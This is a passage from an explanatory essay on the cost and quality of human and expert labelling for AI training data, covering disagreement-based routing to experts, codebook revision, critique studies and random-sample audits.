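People checked fewer than 500,000 pairs at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each, which would put the cost of human labelling below $350,000. The real cost was probably much lower, because Liu and colleagues also report 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or only about 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay.

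These prices are for trained annotators, not specialists. The annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair. Five minutes of a specialist's time at $150 an hour costs $12.50, so having specialists check 100,000 difficult pairs could cost $1.25 million.

The human labels made a large difference. After eight rounds, a reward model trained on the curated data averaged 83.0 on a group of standard tests. A model trained with the same method but no human guidance averaged 74.5, and one trained on uncurated data averaged 72.2.

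The gain also depended on how people checked the replies. In a separate experiment, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two replies raised the score by 0.4 points. Guidance on what to look for in each pair increased the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and language models increased it to 3.2. Labels from people without tools may therefore be poor value, even if they are cheap.

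Land and Bikel's analysis gives some reason to doubt the scores themselves, because it suggested that Skywork-Reward V2 might have been trained on some test labels. Liu and colleagues removed training pairs that overlapped with the test questions, and a stricter check found no further contamination. The comparison between versions with and without human guidance is somewhat more reliable than the scores, because both versions drew on the same pool of data.

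Liu and colleagues also suggest how to spend a budget of $50,000, but their plan exceeds it. They propose 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each, 500,000 model labels with human guidance at $0.05, and several million automatic checks at $0.01. The first two alone cost $50,000. At the same prices, the budget would cover 50,000 human labels, 300,000 guided model labels and a million automatic checks.

The main danger of extending a seed set is that a wrong label can spread. Suppose an anaesthetist wrongly marks an answer recommending 1 mg of granisetron as the worse one. The software may then use that label as an example when language models label similar questions. A reward model trained on the seed set may learn the same preference and reject correct labels among the remaining millions. Agreement between the models doesn't protect against this, because they all learned from the same mistake.

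### Sending experts the disagreements

Another method is to have several models label everything and send experts only the items on which they disagree. In the tutoring project, He and colleagues gave an early version of the codebook to six models from six companies. The models chose among 30 possible labels for 6,595 remarks that the experts had not seen. The score for disagreement on each remark was

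$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 6}$$

Here *p_c* is the share of the six models that chose label *c*. The score is 0 if all six agree and 1 if they all choose different labels. A 5–1 split scores 0.25, a 3–3 split 0.39 and a 2–2–2 split 0.61.

The models need to be different enough to disagree. He et al. first tried giving one model the personas of the two experts, based partly on their doctoral theses, but this changed its labels much less than switching to another company's model did.

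Disagreement among models is a useful guide to which labels are difficult. With the early codebook, the models' F1 score against the experts was 0.30 for the ten labels with the most disagreement and 0.66 for the ten with the least. So even where the models mostly agreed with each other, they often differed from the experts.

Suppose models label 10,000 items. They disagree on 2,000, and half of the resulting labels are wrong. They agree on the other 8,000, and 5% of those labels are wrong. Checking an item takes an expert five minutes and costs $12.50.

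| | Items | Wrong labels | Cost of checking all | Cost per mistake found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 2,000 | 1,000 | $25,000 | $25 |
| Models agree | 8,000 | 400 | $100,000 | $250 |

Checking only the disagreements finds 1,000 of the 1,400 mistakes for a fifth of the cost of checking everything, but it can never find the other 400. If all the models learned Fujii's dose of granisetron, *D* will be 0 and no anaesthetist will see the item. It may well be worth $250 to find a mistake about a drug dose, but probably not to find one about the tone of a restaurant review.

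### Correcting the instructions

An expert who corrects one label has fixed one item, while an expert who corrects the instructions may fix thousands. He and colleagues tested this with the same two experts after the six-month project had ended. They tried three ways of using the models' disagreements to improve the early codebook:

- **Editing.** A model rewrote the definitions, and the experts accepted, rejected or changed the new text.
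- **Answering questions.** A model turned the disagreements into questions about the rules, such as how to tell two similar labels apart. The experts answered, and the model revised the codebook.
- **Labelling with reasons.** Each expert labelled 60 difficult remarks and explained each choice, and the model used the explanations to revise the codebook.

The six models then used each codebook to label the 4,032 remarks on which the experts had already agreed:

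| How the codebook was made | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | Not recorded | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Editing | 53 minutes | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Answering questions | 179 minutes | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Labelling with reasons | 169 minutes | 64.9% |
| Six months of joint work | About 300 hours | 57.8% |

Having experts edit the model's definitions achieved almost nothing. The model had to guess how to resolve each disagreement before the experts saw its text, and they may have found it hard to spot a wrong guess in a plausible definition. Having experts label cases and give their reasons worked best, perhaps because a specific case makes them apply distinctions that they wouldn't think to write down.

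The experts had already spent six months with the data and knew the distinctions well by the time they explained them, so the results don't show that three hours can replace six months. They also labelled with reasons last, after practising with the other two methods. The six-month codebook may have been at a disadvantage too, because the experts didn't change agreed labels when they later refined the rules. With only two experts and one project, the size of the gain is uncertain. Even with the best codebook, more than a third of the labels differed from the experts' own.

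The Microsoft study divided the work in a similar way for longer texts. Three chatbots answered each of 520 questions about companies, and 411 finance professionals chose the best answers and described what they liked and what they would change. They produced 3,853 critiques in 21 days, at about $1.50 each before any platform fees. A language model then used the critiques to revise the answers and the marking rubric.

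Another 100 professionals compared original and revised answers for 50 of the questions without knowing which was which. They rated the revised answers higher, even though the originals were the answers the first group had liked best. Most of the gain came from revising the weaker originals. A version that used the professionals' votes but not their comments did about as well overall. It was better at removing irrelevant material, while the comments led to improvements more specific to finance. Developers who can't afford written comments may therefore get much of the benefit from votes alone.

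These professionals were judging usefulness more than accuracy. Ling and colleagues chose people who regularly read or write such reports but did not require them to have deep knowledge of accounting. About a third of the suggestions for improvement were blank or no longer than five words. The reviewers could easily have missed a wrong profit figure in a well-organised report.

An expert who corrects instructions can also do more damage with a mistake. If an anaesthetist adds a rule that any dose of granisetron below 20 micrograms per kilogram is too low, every model that follows the codebook will apply it to every patient. It is therefore worth having a second expert check new rules, even if a second opinion on every item would be too expensive.

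### Auditing a random sample

None of these methods reliably finds mistakes that all the models share. A random sample can, because it also includes items on which the models agreed. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks miss every mistake is

$$(1-e)^n$$

A developer needs to check roughly 3/*e* randomly chosen labels, where *e* is the fraction that are wrong, to bring the chance of finding no errors below about 5%. If 5% of the labels are wrong, 60 checks are enough, and they cost $750 at $12.50 each. If only one label in 1,000 is wrong, the developer needs 3,000 checks, which cost $37,500.

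Estimating the error rate takes more checks than finding a single mistake, but the number needed hardly depends on the size of the dataset. If reviewers check 500 randomly chosen labels and find 50 wrong, the true rate is probably between about 7% and 13%, whether the dataset has 50,000 items or 26 million. At five minutes each, 500 checks cost $6,250.

When Liu and colleagues audited their automatic filter this way, people agreed with the original label on 86% of the sampled pairs that the filter had kept, and with the new label on 92% of those where it had reversed the label. If the 86% figure holds for all 26 million pairs that passed, people would dispute about 3.6 million of the labels. Not all of these would be mistakes, since people who relabelled the human-checked pairs without help from language models matched the original verdict only 81% of the time on objective questions and 76%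 on subjective ones.

Sampling separately from the items where models agree and those where they disagree is better than drawing a single random sample. In the example with 10,000 items, a random sample of 300 would include about 240 items where the models agree and 60 where they don't. A developer who already plans to check all the disagreements can use all 300 reviews on items where the models agree. If the audit finds an error rate well above the expected 5%, checking more of these items becomes better value.

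A small random sample will probably miss a rare but dangerous mistake. If one item in 1,000 gives a harmful dose, a reviewer who checks 300 random items has a 74% chance of finding none of them. The developer should draw extra samples from subjects where mistakes do the most harm, such as drug doses.

Like other reviewers, the auditors should give their own answer before they see the stored one. They also shouldn't be the people who labelled the seed set or wrote the rules. If the auditors may have learned the same mistake elsewhere, as with Fujii's dose, the developer should pay them to check the label against trial results instead of asking for their opinion.
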